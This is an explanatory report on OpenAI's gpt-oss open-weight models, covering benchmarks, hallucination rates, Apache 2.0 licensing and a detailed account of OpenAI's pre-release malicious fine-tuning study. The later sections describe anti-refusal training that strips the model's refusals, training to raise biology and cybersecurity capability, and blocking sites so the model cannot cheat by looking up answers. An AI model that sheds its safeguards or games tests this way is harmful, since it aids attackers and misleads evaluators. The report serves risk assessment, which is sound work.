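| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 71.5 | 80.1 | 77.0 | 81.4 | 83.3 |
| MMLU (college-level exams) | 85.3 | 90.0 | 87.0 | 93.0 | 93.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 17.3 | 19.0 | 13.4* | 17.7 | 24.9 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 2516 | 2622 | 2073* | 2719 | 2706 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 60.7 | 62.4 | 49.3 | 68.1 | 69.1 |
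| Tau-Bench Retail (customer service) | 54.8 | 67.8 | 57.6 | 65.6 | 70.4 |
| HealthBench (health conversations) | 42.5 | 57.6 | 37.8 | 50.1 | 59.8 |

gpt-oss-120b beat o3-mini on every test in the table and generally came close to o4-mini. It was clearly behind o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified and ahead on HealthBench, where it nearly matched o3.

The AIME results do little to separate the models, although they look the most impressive. Each year's competition has only 30 questions, so one question is worth more than three percentage points, and four of the five models are within two points of each other. The scores are unlikely to come just from memorising the questions during pre-training, because the 2025 competition took place after the models' knowledge cutoff and gpt-oss-120b did almost as well on it as on the 2024 one.

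gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were less than two points apart on SWE-bench Verified, but the larger model led by almost nine points on GPQA Diamond and by 15 on HealthBench. OpenAI attributed the smaller model's lower GPQA Diamond score to its size, because the test relies more on knowledge.

OpenAI's launch post described the models more favorably than its model card did. The post claimed that gpt-oss-120b matched or exceeded o4-mini on Codeforces, MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam and Tau-Bench, and outperformed it on HealthBench and AIME. The model card supports the claims about Humanity's Last Exam, Tau-Bench Retail and HealthBench, but it shows o4-mini ahead on Codeforces, MMLU and both years of AIME. The model card's more cautious description, "close to o4-mini", is fairer. The post also claimed that gpt-oss-20b matched or exceeded o3-mini on the same tests, but it scored lower on MMLU and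 Tau-Bench Retail. On Humanity's Last Exam, it beat o3-mini only with tools, and without them it scored 10.9% against o3-mini's 13.4%.

The models were also weaker in some languages. OpenAI tested them on professional translations of MMLU into 14 languages, and gpt-oss-120b averaged 81.3%, just above o3-mini and about four points below o4-mini. It scored 85.9% in Spanish but 72.3% in Swahili and 62.4% in Yoruba. gpt-oss-20b scored 50.1% in Yoruba, on a test where random guessing would score about 25%. OpenAI had presented the models as a way to lower barriers in emerging markets, but these results suggest that speakers of some African languages would benefit less.

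### Wrong answers to factual questions

The models' worst results were on short factual questions. OpenAI tested them without web access on SimpleQA, which has about 4,000 such questions, and on PersonQA, which asks for public facts about people. A model can answer correctly, answer incorrectly or decline to answer. OpenAI calls the share of incorrect answers the hallucination rate.

| | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini |
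|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, correct | 6.7% | 16.8% | 23.4% |
| SimpleQA, incorrect | 91.4% | 78.2% | 75.0% |
| PersonQA, correct | 15.5% | 29.8% | 35.6% |
| PersonQA, incorrect | 53.2% | 49.1% | 36.1% |

SimpleQA is a hard test. gpt-oss-120b got 78% of it wrong and o4-mini got three-quarters wrong, so these figures don't measure how often a model is wrong about facts in general. But they do show that a confident answer from either gpt-oss model is poor evidence that it knows something obscure.

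OpenAI said the results were expected because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. Knowing less explains the low number of correct answers better than the high number of wrong ones, since a model could decline to answer when it doesn't know. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-120b declined only 5% of the questions. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 94% of the time, compared with 98% for o4-mini, so its lower score there came from knowing less. On PersonQA, the figures were 70% for gpt-oss-120b and 56% for o4-mini, so it also guessed more often when it didn't know the answer.

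Later independent testing found the same weakness. Artificial Analysis' 2026 comparison, *GPT-5.6 Luna (max) vs. gpt-oss-120b (high)*, lists a score of −49 for gpt-oss-120b on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that deducts points for wrong answers. GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, scored −10.

OpenAI noted that browsing tends to reduce hallucinations because the model can look up what it does not know. This is a reasonable solution for many applications, but it does not help a factory or bank that chose a downloadable model to keep it off the internet, unless the organisation connects the model to its own documents.

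### Independent results in August 2025

The day after the launch, Artificial Analysis compared gpt-oss with other companies' models on its Intelligence Index, which combines several test results into one score.

| Model | Index score | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B 2507 (Alibaba) | 64 | 235 billion | 22 billion |
| DeepSeek R1 0528 | 59 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
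| gpt-oss-120b | 58 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48 | 21 billion | 3.6 billion |

Artificial Analysis placed gpt-oss-120b above o3-mini and below o4-mini and o3, which broadly agrees with OpenAI's model card. Among models with downloadable weights, it was the best American one but not the best overall.

The main advantage of gpt-oss-120b was efficiency. It scored within a point of DeepSeek's R1 with about a seventh of the active parameters and a file less than a tenth of the size. Artificial Analysis called it the most intelligent model that could run on a single H100, and gpt-oss-20b the most intelligent that could run on a consumer GPU.

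gpt-oss-120b was also brief for a reasoning model. Even at its high setting it wrote 21 million tokens to complete the index, about a quarter of what o4-mini needed and half of what o3 needed. Hosting companies charged a median of $0.15 per million tokens of input and $0.69 per million tokens of output, against $1.10 and $4.40 for o4-mini. At those prices, gpt-oss-120b's output for the whole index would have cost about one twenty-fifth as much as o4-mini's.

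Artificial Analysis concluded that neither model had a particular area of weakness. That may have been true of the tests in its index, but it was too generous given the hallucination rates OpenAI had published the day before.

By November 2026, gpt-oss-120b scored only 4 on the index, which was low even among open-weight models of similar size. Its score fell from 58 mostly because the tests got harder. Raschka (2026) notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the evaluations change between versions of the index. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 led overall with 58. At its launch, gpt-oss-120b was the best American open-weight model, a position Amazon's Ergo now holds.

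## What does the Apache 2.0 licence allow, and are the models open source?

OpenAI released both gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell them without paying OpenAI or asking its permission. It also attached a two-sentence usage policy that adds very little. Despite the licence, the models do not meet the main definition of open source AI because OpenAI did not release its training data or training code.

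### What Apache 2.0 allows

The licence was written for software and dates from January 2004, fifteen years before GPT-2. SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* grants everyone who receives the work a worldwide, royalty-free copyright licence to copy it, modify it and distribute it with or without changes. It sets no limit on purpose, country, revenue or number of users, and no clause forbids fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals. It isn't a copyleft licence, so people who distribute modified versions don't have to release them on the same terms.

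The permission is perpetual and irrevocable. OpenAI could put stricter terms on its next open model, but it can't withdraw these rights from people who already have gpt-oss.

It is unclear whether anyone owns a copyright in the weights, because copyright normally protects what people create and a training program sets the weights automatically. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, takes no position in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* and expects the law to become clearer over time. The uncertainty is more of a problem for OpenAI than for users, because if weights have no copyright, people will not need OpenAI's copyright permission and OpenAI will find it harder to enforce the licence's conditions.

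Apache 2.0 includes a patent licence because copyright permission alone might not be enough if OpenAI held patents on methods the models use. The patent licence covers any patents OpenAI controls that gpt-oss necessarily infringes. It does not cover other people's patents, or OpenAI patents that only a user's own changes infringe.

Anyone who sues claiming that gpt-oss infringes a patent loses this patent licence. For example, if a chipmaker runs gpt-oss-120b and sues a cloud company, claiming that the model uses the chipmaker's patented compression method, the chipmaker loses its patent licence for gpt-oss on the day it files, even though OpenAI is not the defendant. It keeps the copyright licence and could still sue over a patent unrelated to gpt-oss.

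The licence has no copyleft restrictions, but it does not remove all patent risk. OpenAI therefore overstates the protection when it tells developers, on its page for the open models, that they can build "without worrying about copyleft restrictions or patent risk". It supplies the models "as is", with no warranty that they don't infringe other people's rights, so a developer sued for infringement could not expect OpenAI to pay. The licence also excludes OpenAI's liability to users for other losses, as far as the law allows. That exclusion does not obviously apply to someone who never accepted the licence, such as a person harmed by a user's product.

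### A company that sells a fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b

Suppose a small company fine-tunes gpt-oss-20b on insurance claims and sells copies of the result to insurers. It owes OpenAI no fee or share of revenue, and it does not have to tell OpenAI about the product or publish the new weights. Its obligations are mostly about paperwork:

- It must give each customer a copy of the Apache licence.
- It must put prominent notices on the files it changed.
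- It must keep the copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices that came with the original.
- It may say that the product is based on gpt-oss-20b, but it may not use OpenAI's name or trademarks as its own brand.

The company has very little to preserve. Some Apache projects include a file called NOTICE, whose credits must stay with every copy, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b*, the model's file listing on the sharing site Hugging Face, has no such file. In OpenAI's *Update LICENSE*, an employee replaced the line "Copyright 2025 OpenAI" in the licence file with the blank template. The rule about marking changed files is hard to apply to weights. A programmer can add a comment to source code, but a weights file is a long list of numbers, and fine-tuning may alter all of them. A clear statement in the accompanying documentation is probably the nearest equivalent.

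The company can sell its version on its own terms and even forbid customers to copy it. Customers who dislike those terms can still download OpenAI's original, without the insurance training. Nvidia, which did not develop the model, has similarly added its own terms. Its *GPT OSS 20B Overview* places use of the model on Nvidia's trial service under Nvidia's own licence and lists Apache 2.0 as additional information.

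Apart from the copy of the licence, the company owes its customers only what its contract with them and ordinary law require. The insurers will probably want some assurance that the product works, and the company may charge for a warranty. It must give that warranty on its own behalf, and if a customer makes a claim against OpenAI because of it, the company has to cover OpenAI's liability. OpenAI doesn't help debug models that others host and refers their users to community forums and public bug trackers, so the company has to deal with the problem if the model invents a fact about an insurance claim.

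The notice conditions apply only when someone distributes copies. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access does not have to give customers a copy of the Apache licence.

The licence also puts no restrictions on the text or code that the model generates. The Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that publishes the licence, reached this conclusion about gpt-oss-20b in an August 2026 draft review of AI tools.

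### The two-sentence usage policy

OpenAI's *USAGE POLICY* for gpt-oss-20b is two sentences long. In the first, OpenAI says it aims for people to use its tools safely, responsibly and democratically, with as much control as possible over how they use them. The second contains the only requirement: "By using OpenAI gpt-oss-20b, you agree to comply with all applicable law."

OpenAI is much stricter about its hosted services. Its *Usage policies* (2025) rule out academic dishonesty, political campaigning, and automated high-stakes decisions in areas such as medicine and law enforcement without human review. The gpt-oss policy has no such list, so it allows a political party to use the model to write campaign leaflets wherever that is legal.

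The policy probably doesn't bind everyone who downloads the model. OpenAI worded it as an agreement that people make by using gpt-oss, but courts are often reluctant to enforce terms that a person had no reasonable chance to see. This matters little in practice, because users have to obey the law anyway. At most, the policy might let OpenAI sue a user who breaks the law for breach of contract.

OpenAI's model card lists the policy and the licence side by side, but its help page makes the broad permissions of Apache 2.0 "subject to" the policy. If the policy were a condition of the licence, a user who broke any law, however minor or unjust, could lose the right to run the model. That would be a restriction on use, and gpt-oss would no longer be under plain Apache 2.0.

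The licence file does not support this reading, because it contains the standard Apache text, which never mentions the policy and has no clause that ends the copyright licence if the use is unlawful. The policy is better read as a separate promise, if it binds anyone at all. Google's Gemma 4 is also under Apache 2.0, and its model card links to a list of prohibited uses. A draft from the Apache Software Foundation similarly treats that list as separate from the licence.

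People who redistribute gpt-oss do not appear to have to include the usage policy either, because it is not one of the notices that Apache 2.0 requires them to keep. Kenan023214 removed the file from a copy on Hugging Face (*Delete USAGE_POLICY*). A customer of the insurance company might therefore never see the policy.

### Comparison with Llama and DeepSeek

Meta's terms are more restrictive. The *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* requires companies above the 700-million-user limit, which Altman had promised not to copy, to get Meta's permission. Everyone else has to follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which is part of the licence. The Apache Software Foundation also found restrictions on using Llama 4's outputs to improve other models.

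DeepSeek's terms for R1 are at least as permissive as OpenAI's. DeepSeek released the model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows use, modification and sale as long as copies include the copyright and permission notices. Unlike Apache 2.0, the MIT licence does not require people to mark their changes, but it has no express patent licence, which could make Apache 2.0 more attractive to a cautious company.

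Some newer Chinese models have stricter terms. According to the foundation's draft, businesses selling access to Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's biggest Qwen3.8 model need a separate agreement once their revenue passes a threshold.

### Do the models meet the definition of open source AI?

The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it. To make these freedoms practical, the developer must also provide three components, even when offering only weights.

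| Component | What the definition requires | What OpenAI released for gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Data information | A complete description of the training data, including its sources, selection and filtering, and where to get any that is public or for sale | The main subjects, a size of "trillions of tokens", the June 2024 cutoff, and a mention of filters reused from GPT-4o |
| Code | The complete code for processing the data, training the system and running it | The tokenizer, code for running the models, software for the harmony format and example tools, but no data-processing or training code |
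| Parameters | The weights, under terms that the initiative approves | The final weights under Apache 2.0, but not the base models from before post-training |

gpt-oss passes on parameters, although a researcher who wanted to study what post-training changed would miss the base models. It clearly fails on data information and passes only part of the code requirement. The model card is informative about the models' design and test results, but nobody could use it to build a substantially equivalent training set, which is the purpose of the data requirement. The Open Source Initiative does not certify individual models, so there is no official verdict.

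The European Open Source AI Index's *GPT OSS* entry also links to no training data or training code, but it is less reliable on other points. It lists the base models' weights as available, but the link leads to the finished models. It also describes the Apache licence as covering only the weights, but according to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI released the tokenizer, the code for running the models and the tools under the same licence.

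The definition of open-source AI does not always require developers to publish their training data, although TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches Its First 'Open' AI Models Since 2019* says it does. A hospital could train a model on patient records and keep them private, as long as it described them in enough detail for another hospital to assemble a similar set from its own patients. OpenAI could likewise have met the requirement by describing any data it had no right to share.

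### The dispute over the label

Some of the press, including VentureBeat, called the models open source without qualification. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Finally Lives Up to Its Name* described them as "free and open-source". There is a reasonable case for the term, since Apache 2.0 is an established open-source licence that gives people the legal right to use, study, modify and share what they download.

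Developers can also do a great deal without the training code. In slides on the definition, the OSPO Alliance (2025), a group that promotes open-source offices in organisations, listed the objection that thousands of modified versions of Llama prove this, and another that none of the leading commercial releases qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) similarly found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined provided the data information the definition requires. If almost no important model qualifies, critics can argue that the definition is too demanding to be useful.

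The Open Source Initiative argues that open source should let outsiders modify a system on equal terms with its original developers. Downloaders can fine-tune gpt-oss to add a skill or change its behaviour, but unlike OpenAI, they can't remove a doubtful source from the training data and retrain the model, or check how well OpenAI's filters worked. Some programmers point out that open-source software never had to come with a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program. The initiative replies that compilers are standardised, so programmers can usually find another one, but each developer's training code is different.

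Volunteers testing the definition found that several models met it, including Pythia from EleutherAI and OLMo from the research institute AI2, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. The United Nations University was therefore right that gpt-oss is not truly open source, but wrong to contrast it with Llama on this point. Goldman also called the gpt-oss models hardly open, partly because she believed that OpenAI had not described how they select their experts, but the model card does describe this.

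Some free-software advocates would set a stricter test than the initiative's, and gpt-oss would fail that too. According to the OSPO Alliance slides, the Free Software Foundation would call an application nonfree if its developers withheld private medical data used in training, though it thought using the application might be ethically excusable. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy was unsure whether respecting users' rights requires publicly available training data, and expected a good answer to take at least a decade.

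The stronger case is against calling the models open source, because others would need most of what OpenAI withheld to rebuild or fully inspect them. "Open-weight" is more accurate, and the Open Source Initiative uses that term too. *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever* (O'Brien, 2026), by the initiative's executive director, defends both open weights and open source AI against possible American restrictions but names them separately.

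OpenAI mostly avoids calling the models open source. Asked on its help page whether they are, it answers that it calls them "open models" or "open-weight". In the launch post, OpenAI used "open-sourcing" for the tokenizer and the harmony software, whose code it did publish. The name gpt-oss is an exception, since "OSS" is a common abbreviation for open-source software.

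## How did OpenAI simulate an attacker who retrains the model?

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated the potential for misuse by sending the finished model dangerous requests and reporting how often it refuses. Wallace and colleagues cite Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama as recent examples. These tests cover only the released version. Since fine-tuning can remove refusals and add harmful skills, even a perfect refusal score is weak evidence of what an attacker could do with the weights.

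OpenAI therefore retrained gpt-oss-120b itself before the release to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. It calls this malicious fine-tuning (MFT). In a 2024 comment to the US government, OpenAI had already argued that rigorous tests of an open-weight model should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify it, including fine-tuning.

This kind of test was rare. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported one before release. Thinking Machines, another American AI company, later took a similar approach with its Inkling models. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's adversarial fine-tuning of these models, on the grounds that refusals are not a durable safeguard once the weights are public.

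### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who understands machine learning, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and can collect specialised data on a harmful subject. They suggest a seven-figure sum in US dollars for the attacker's computing budget. However, the attacker lacks the expertise and computing power to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

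*GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) reports an average rental price of $2.36 per hour for an Nvidia H100 in June 2025. At that price, $1 million pays for about 424,000 hours, a fifth of the 2.1 million hours that OpenAI needed to train gpt-oss-120b. The whole run would cost about $5 million, so an attacker with a budget in the upper seven figures could afford the computing for a final run of that size. The main obstacles would be expertise, data and the cost of earlier experiments.

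OpenAI was better equipped than this attacker in some ways. It used the same reinforcement learning system as for its own reasoning models, along with unpublished data and help from o3. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that few organisations outside the major AI labs have the infrastructure and expertise for such experiments. The study therefore probably overstates what most criminals or terrorist groups could achieve by the same methods. But Wallace and colleagues do not report what their training runs cost, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI spent as much as its imagined attacker could.

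The High threshold in biology is about helping novices, but simulating an expert is still relevant because one skilled person could retrain gpt-oss and put the result online for novices to download. People already share thousands of open models that they have fine-tuned to disable safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues.

The assumptions leave out anyone with more resources, such as a government or a well-funded company. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining, perhaps without intending any harm, and then releases the weights for others to build on. Wallace and colleagues recognise that training for harmless purposes in science or security can also produce dangerous abilities, but their experiments cover only as much extra training as the assumed attacker could manage.

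Organisations that can build a comparable model themselves have less need of gpt-oss, so leaving them out is easier to defend than leaving out the start-up. The start-up might be unable to build such a model but still have the money and data to improve one far more than OpenAI did.

### Removing refusals

Wallace and colleagues retrained the model in two ways. One was anti-refusal training, an added stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded gpt-oss for complying with the dangerous requests OpenAI had taught it to refuse. The resulting "helpful-only" version refused nearly 0% of unsafe requests.

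The helpful-only version also kept its performance on general tests such as GPQA. This matters because careless retraining can damage a model, and testing a version that no longer refused requests but was less capable would make gpt-oss look safer than it is. OpenAI had already used the same process to make helpful-only versions of other models, including ChatGPT agent.

An attacker could realistically get this far. Several earlier studies used ordinary fine-tuning on examples to remove open models' refusals. Researchers have tried to build models that resist such changes, but Casper and colleagues found that the best defences withstood only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning when other researchers attacked them.

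Wallace and colleagues report results for the helpful-only version separately from those for the versions with further training, which helps to show why a score changed. A model that fails a question about biological weapons may not know the answer or may have refused to give it. A gain from anti-refusal training mostly reflects greater willingness to answer, and any further gain from specialised training reflects greater ability.

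### Raising ability in biology

The other kind of retraining tried to make the model as capable as possible in one dangerous field. OpenAI made one version for biology and another for cybersecurity, and used the highest reasoning level for both training and testing. It relied mainly on reinforcement learning because this could add skills without weakening the model's reasoning. gpt-oss had already had a lot of reinforcement learning on many subjects, so the team expected more training to improve specific skills rather than make the model much more capable overall.

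For biology, OpenAI combined five broad kinds of data:

- public sets of questions and tasks in biology and chemistry
- its own unpublished sets, one of which it made with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous biological agents
- laboratory procedures containing deliberate errors, which the model had to find
- web-browsing tasks that OpenAI had used to train Deep Research, its tool for researching questions online
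- the data from the anti-refusal training

OpenAI created the set of faulty procedures because early experiments showed that the model trailed human experts most at finding such errors. It had o3 insert mistakes into existing procedures and trained gpt-oss to identify them. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of the data probably took more expertise than a novice would have, which makes the result more useful as an upper limit on what a novice could do alone.

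gpt-oss could already browse the web, but OpenAI also trained it to do so more effectively, by alternating between reasoning, searching and reading the results. OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing substantially improved scores on tests of biological risk. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss can connect it to the web, so testing it without a browser would have underestimated the danger.

OpenAI did not try to restore the biological knowledge it had limited during pre-training, though an attacker might. It had filtered out hazardous documents and roughly halved the text it used from several biology datasets. To estimate the effect of the halving, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose training data it had not reduced in the same way. It gave both models the same anti-refusal training.

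gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Wallace and colleagues took this as a sign that an attacker might not gain much quickly by training it on more biology text. That inference is weaker for the documents that OpenAI filtered out entirely, and they acknowledge that putting these back might have raised the scores further.

### Raising ability in cybersecurity

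OpenAI trained the cybersecurity version on capture-the-flag exercises, a common form of competition among security specialists. The organisers hide a short piece of secret text, called the flag, behind a deliberate weakness. They might put it on a computer running a vulnerable website, inside a program that contestants have to take apart, or in a message with flawed encryption. Contestants prove they have exploited the weakness by producing the flag. These exercises suit reinforcement learning because a computer can easily check the answer.

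The challenges came from public competitions, including Google's. An in-house expert at OpenAI sorted them by whether they required high-school, collegiate or professional skills, though some remained uncategorised. OpenAI trained the model on the 264 high-school, collegiate and uncategorised challenges. The model worked on them in an isolated computing environment, where it could type commands, use standard security-testing tools and browse the web.

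OpenAI kept the professional challenges out of training and saved them for the final test, because a high score on exercises the model had trained on might only mean that it had learned their solutions. OpenAI used Cybench, a separate public set, to decide when to stop training, since a model that trains too long on the same exercises can improve on them while getting worse at new ones. The team first removed a few Cybench challenges that overlapped with its other sets.

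The final tests also included five simulated computer networks, in which the model had to combine several steps into a complete attack. The High threshold includes automating entire operations, which these networks test more directly than the competition challenges do, but Wallace and colleagues say the networks are still simpler than real corporate systems.

The team also tried alternatives to reinforcement learning. It trained gpt-oss on successful solutions by an unreleased precursor to o3, and it had the model propose several next steps and choose the best one. Neither method helped much. The team also estimated how much an attacker could gain by letting the model try repeatedly, but a high success rate would require so many attempts that it would be hard to attack a live system unnoticed.

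OpenAI's training data covered cryptography puzzles well but contained no real zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. This gap is significant because automating the search for such flaws is another way for a model to reach High capability. The tools were also basic, whereas an attacker could combine gpt-oss with other models, or have one copy plan an attack and delegate parts of it to other copies.

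Casper and colleagues list ways to modify a model that fine-tuning studies leave out, such as merging it with another model or deleting selected parameters. Nobody has shown that these would make gpt-oss more dangerous than OpenAI's retraining did, but the "worst case" in the title of OpenAI's study covers only the methods OpenAI tried.

### How OpenAI stopped the models from looking up answers

Contestants often publish their solutions after a capture-the-flag competition, so a model with a browser could look up the answers. Training would then reward the model for finding solutions online, and it would learn little about breaking into computers. Looking up answers would also inflate its test scores.

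OpenAI had o3 search the web for every site that contained a solution or the source code for one of the challenges. The team repeated the search a few times to make the list more complete and then blocked the sites. It also blocked any page that contained a challenge's flag or name, except for a few names that were ordinary cybersecurity terms. Wallace and colleagues saw no cases of cheating with the browser.

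The biology tests had similar protections. On a test about errors in published laboratory procedures, OpenAI blocked sites where the model could find the original versions. An automated classifier flagged possible cheating, and staff reviewed every flagged case. OpenAI also reran o3 on this test with a list of blocked sites to make the comparison with gpt-oss fair.

Blocking websites does not help if the answers were in a model's pre-training data. OpenAI avoided this problem on some biology tests by using unpublished questions. For a new test called TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote down lab procedures that they had used and that were not available online, then wrote questions about what might go wrong. But the professional hacking challenges were public, so gpt-oss's training data may have included some of their solutions. That would make its score too high, which is the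 safer error in a study that aims to estimate the worst case.

### The two questions and the comparison models

OpenAI used the retrained models to help assess absolute risk, which is whether an attacker could push gpt-oss-120b to High capability, and marginal risk, which is whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do. Each assessment needed different comparison models.

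| Comparison model | What it represented | How OpenAI prepared it |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | A strong closed model that OpenAI had rated below High | Helpful-only version for biology, ordinary version for cybersecurity |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking | What an attacker could already download | No retraining and no browser, but prompts that got around refusals |
| Perplexity Deep Research | Roughly what an open model could do with a browser | None |

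The comparison with o3 addressed the first question. OpenAI had already rated o3 below High in both fields, so a retrained gpt-oss that was less capable than o3 should also be below High. A more capable gpt-oss would not necessarily have been High, because o3 might have been well below the threshold. The argument depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly and on the tests reflecting real danger.

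On several biology tests, Wallace and colleagues could also compare the models with human experts. They had no human scores for cybersecurity, but expected that a professional could get through all five simulated networks and solve most of the capture-the-flag challenges. They used the ordinary version of o3 for cybersecurity because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

For the second question, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the three open models. It also used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial research tool, as a rough substitute for an open model with web access, because Perplexity's public statements implied that the tool ran on DeepSeek's R1. SecureBio's outside tests also included R1 with a browser.

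OpenAI tried hard to improve gpt-oss in biology but did not retrain the open models it was compared with, which would probably have scored higher with the same treatment. The study is therefore more likely to overstate the risk that gpt-oss added than to understate it. If another open model matches the retrained gpt-oss without retraining, that is good evidence that attackers already had something comparable.

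Wallace and colleagues wanted to find out whether gpt-oss advanced the frontier in biology and cybersecurity, but in cybersecurity they compared it only with o3 and tested no rival open models. They explained that even the most capable released models were still well below High capability in that field. This is a reason to worry less about absolute risk, but it does not show how much gpt-oss added to what hackers could already download.

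Wallace and colleagues also write that OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier releases because it could not meaningfully intervene after publishing the weights. That is just as much a reason to care about absolute risk, and they accept that developers should consider both.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, not the study, decided whether gpt-oss was High, after reviewing the tests. The original abstract says the results contributed to the decision to release the model. The version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, instead says the results led Wallace and colleagues to believe that the net new harm from the release "is limited".

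### Self-improvement, and what OpenAI withheld

OpenAI did not try to maximise the model's ability in AI self-improvement, the third category in its Preparedness Framework. Wallace and colleagues judged that gpt-oss was not close to the High capability threshold in this category and that a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to change this. The model's original training had already included many software engineering and research tasks, so they thought it had little hidden ability left to bring out.

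This judgement is reasonable, but OpenAI did not test it by attempting the retraining. It did run the released model and the helpful-only version on tests of programming and AI research, and both fell clearly short of High. It fine-tuned only gpt-oss-120b because it assumed the smaller gpt-oss-20b would be less dangerous.

OpenAI did not release the weights of the retrained models. It described its methods only in general terms, because a detailed account could have helped people repeat them for harmful purposes. Wallace and colleagues thought the value of openness about the process outweighed the risk of publishing this much. METR and the other outside reviewers received more, including a detailed description of the training data and transcripts from tests of a retrained o4-mini.

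Other researchers can copy the general approach but cannot repeat the experiments exactly. OpenAI also did not share the scores that would have counted as High in biology or its reasons for choosing them, though it told METR that it had set these thresholds internally in advance.

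## What did the retrained models score on biology and cybersecurity tests?

Retraining made gpt-oss-120b give far more information about biological threats, mainly because it stopped refusing to answer. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and it scored below o3 on most of OpenAI's tests. Retraining changed its cybersecurity results little, and it completed none of the simulated network attacks unaided. Without OpenAI's thresholds for High capability in biology, readers can compare the results only with those of human experts and other models.

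Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b, while the model card covers the released version. As a result, some numbers and a few rankings differ between the two documents.

### Scores on OpenAI's four biology tests

The study used four main biology tests. Two, the long-form questions and the tacit knowledge test, mostly measure what a model knows about creating biological threats. The other two, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, measure whether it can work out why a laboratory procedure failed.

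Wallace and colleagues published most of their scores as charts. The scores here are percentages from a third party's transcription of those charts, so small differences deserve little weight. The transcription agrees with the paper's text except in two places, noted below.

| | Long-form questions | Tacit knowledge | ProtocolQA | Troubleshooting-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b before retraining | 0.0 | 68.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
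| Refusals removed | 62.5 | 67.0 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, with browsing | 66.9 | 75.4 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Refusals removed, with browsing and biology training | 71.5 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 72.0 | 76.9 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 74.4 | 68.7 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 66.6 | 74.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 76.8 | 67.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
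| Human experts | about 20 | 80 | 54 | 36.4 |

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser, and the table supports this. The specialised biology training added less than five points on every test, and only 0.3 points on tacit knowledge.

### Questions about creating biological threats

The long-form test, which OpenAI built with Gryphon Scientific, covers five stages of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The model writes a detailed answer, and another language model marks it against a rubric. OpenAI checked this marking against a biosecurity expert's judgement and adjusted both the marking and the rubric.

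gpt-oss-120b scored zero before retraining because it refused to answer. Once OpenAI removed the refusals, it scored 62.5%, before any specialised training. Most of the ability was therefore already in the weights that OpenAI planned to release, and only the refusals stood in the way. But an attacker could get similar answers elsewhere, since DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 Thinking both scored higher than the fully retrained gpt-oss.

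Experts scored about 20%. Every model that answered scored more than three times as high, including o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. So beating the experts on this test is weak evidence that a model has reached High capability.

The tacit knowledge test uses multiple-choice questions about what people in the field know but rarely write down. Answering one might require contacting the scientists who wrote a paper or having tried a procedure. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific never published the questions, so the models could not have memorised them.

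The 80% expert score in the table is a consensus score, based on the answer that experts chose most often for each question. An individual expert at the 80th percentile, who did better than about four-fifths of the group, scored 63%. All the models scored above 63% but below 80%.

Browsing raised gpt-oss's score by about eight points, which suggests that some of this supposedly unwritten knowledge can be found or pieced together online. Wallace and colleagues also tried using more computing power, by having several copies of the model answer each question independently and taking the most common answer, but the score did not rise as they added copies.

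The retrained gpt-oss and o3 scored roughly the same, but the sources disagree about which was ahead. The study's text gives gpt-oss a one-point lead, while the transcribed chart has o3 ahead by about a point. The model card also ranks o3 first.

### Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures

ProtocolQA is based on published laboratory procedures, which biologists call protocols. Each question adds a serious error to a procedure, describes the result of carrying it out, and asks how to fix it. OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions from an existing test and made them harder by requiring short written answers.

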